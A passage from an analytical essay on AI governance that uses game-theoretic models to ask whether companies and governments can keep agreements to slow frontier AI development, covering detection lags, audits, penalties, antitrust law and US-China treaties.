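The earlier example, in which two companies start level with safety research, shows how much the lag matters. In that example, racing raises a company's own profit by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and pacing has half of each effect. Both companies discount the future at 20 percent a year.

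Suppose one company secretly starts to race. Its rival doesn't find out until the first new capability comes out, one lag later. The rival then starts to race too, but its faster work takes another lag to reach customers. Between the two releases, the cheater's profit grows at 20 percent a year instead of the 5 percent it would get from pacing. After that, both race forever.

If the hazard is 0.1 a year and the lag is *L* years, cheating is worth 10 − 5e<sup>−0.1*L*</sup> times annual profit, measured from the day the first secret capability comes out. Joint pacing is worth 6.7 times annual profit. Cheating is therefore more profitable only if *L* is more than about four years, and a lag of a few months would not be enough. But secrecy is most dangerous to an agreement that companies only slightly prefer to racing. At a hazard of 0.06, just above the level at which pacing becomes possible,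 cheating is more profitable once the lag exceeds about eight months.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could detect violations sooner, because they can see a large training run when it begins, months before customers see the resulting model. They can also check whether a company keeps promises that outsiders can't verify, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. If a rumour of cheating is false, they can say so before anyone retaliates.

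Audits can help hold companies to promises and laws to slow down only if evaluators see enough and can tell somebody who will act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, doubts that audits will have "teeth" and thinks a company that wanted to could game its risk reports fairly easily. For example, he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Evaluators who report only to the company's own board wouldn't help either, because rivals could not respond to a breach they never learned about.

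### What a law adds

A law doesn't depend on rivals to punish a breach, but its penalty has to be large. In Gan's model, a company worth $1 trillion would gain about $27 billion for each month it saved by secretly exceeding a common speed limit. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the fine would have to be about $108 billion per month saved to offset the gain.

The power to block a model, which Amodei wants to give the authorities, may work better than a fine. If a company gained three months by cheating, a regulator could cancel its head start by delaying its model for three months. If the company had only a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the delay would have to be about a year to deter cheating. A delay takes away something the company certainly has, and no court has to work out what the head start was worth. But blocking a release would come too late if the danger arose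 during secret training.

A regulator also has to be willing to use its powers. Blocking the best American model for a year would anger the developer's customers and shareholders, and politicians would hear that China was about to catch up. If companies expect the regulator to give in, the power to block a model won't deter them.

### Competition law and incumbents

Competition law may hinder a voluntary agreement to slow down. Companies that agree to produce less usually want to raise prices, and buyers could suspect the same motive when AI companies agree to improve their products more slowly. The White House accord does not address speed, but its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's view that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

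American antitrust law leaves some room for agreements between competitors. Gan points to Department of Justice guidance under which officials judge qualifying research ventures and work on standards by a *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on safety standards or the pace of research would be much easier to defend than one on prices or output, but it could still hurt customers. In Gan's model, a common rule leaves more computing power for serving customers but delays better AI systems. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

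A law passed by Congress would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey a legal speed limit don't need an agreement with each other. This gives Amodei a practical reason to ask for legislation, besides the difficulty of trusting his rivals.

Critics of regulation worry that rules will protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings of this kind from Cory Doctorow and Horowitz. A $20 million audit would cost a start-up with $100 million a fifth of its money, but would cost a company worth more than a trillion dollars less than 0.002% of its value. A common speed limit also protects the leaders, because nobody can overtake if everyone moves at the same speed.

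Rules that apply only above a capability threshold avoid much of this. A start-up below the threshold could move as fast as it liked while the leaders waited. Similarly, in the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races until it catches up. Letting start-ups catch up would help competition, but it would also bring more companies to the frontier, and each might add its own danger.

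Some of the proposals look less self-serving than the critics suggest. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules. An incumbent seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. OpenAI's position is less clear, because Greg Brockman co-wrote its proposal for limits but has also backed the political action committee that campaigned against AI rules.

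A company that would profit from a rule may still be right about the danger. A limit on the speed of AI development could both raise the leading companies' profits and lower the risk of disaster, and legislators could then tax the extra profit.

### States outside the rule

An American law can't bind a Chinese company in China, and no court can make either government keep a promise to the other. Schelling's whalers had the same problem with hunters outside their agreement. Amodei proposes keeping China behind through export controls while the United States seeks an agreement. How far America can slow down without losing its lead depends on the estimates given earlier, but a lead can only provide time to reach an agreement.

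As a first step, the two governments agreed in September to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI, but the channel could prevent false alarms. These matter more between governments than between companies because a frightened government may do something more harmful than speed up its AI development.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and separately the AI Futures Project, describe how the United States and China might keep an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such a threat gives a country that cheats something worse to fear than a race, but it also makes a mistake more dangerous. In Root's model, the option of sabotage made the rivalry worse.

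An agreement between states also has to hold as the gain from cheating changes. In the repeated game, with δ at 0.9 and immediate detection, a state that cheats gains 2 points at once and then loses 2 points in every later period, for a total discounted loss of 18. The agreement holds under these conditions. If the gain from cheating grows by 20 percent each period as AI becomes more powerful, and everything else stays the same, the gain exceeds 18 after 13 periods and the agreement fails.

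The treaty may fail well before period 13. If both governments know that they will be racing in period 13, neither has anything to lose by cheating in period 12. Both can foresee that too, so they have no reason to hold back in period 11, and so on back to the first period. A treaty with fixed terms is therefore poorly suited to a technology whose military value keeps rising. The governments would have to agree in advance to tighten inspections or raise the penalty as the stakes rose. They could also keep the stakes lower by agreeing to stop below the level of capability that would give either side a decisive advantage.

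An agreement to slow down is more likely to hold if the danger also grows. When racing exposes both countries to a larger disaster, retaliation hurts the cheater more. Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for companies but think it might apply to the United States and China. If it does, racing stops being an equilibrium once the danger is high enough. The two governments would have to agree that it was that high, and they might not find out until they had raced for some time.

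### What would count as a test

Anthropic will soon have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If it starts in January, we will learn little about whether such promises hold, because the work on safeguards may simply have taken six weeks. We would learn more if Anthropic waited again after a rival had released a clearly better model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, so investors might not be patient.

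In the baseline case of Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three companies has no effect on the other two. If OpenAI and Google also postponed training runs, without an incident of their own to explain it, that would be evidence that companies respond to a good example more than Gan assumes. If they sped up, that would be evidence that restraint by one company mainly helps its rivals.

A law would face its first serious test when a regulator told the leading company to stop training a model it wanted to finish. The test would show whether the company obeyed and whether its rivals had to stop at the same threshold. Comparing their pace with that of companies below the threshold would help show whether the law caused any slowdown. If the companies below it slowed down just as much, the cause might be a shortage of chips or a fall in investment instead.

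Evaluators should be judged by whether they find breaches that companies want to hide. A year without reported cheating could mean that everyone kept the rules or that nobody looked hard enough. Regulators could find out which by having a company start a secret training run that only a few of its executives know about, then timing how long the evaluators take to notice.
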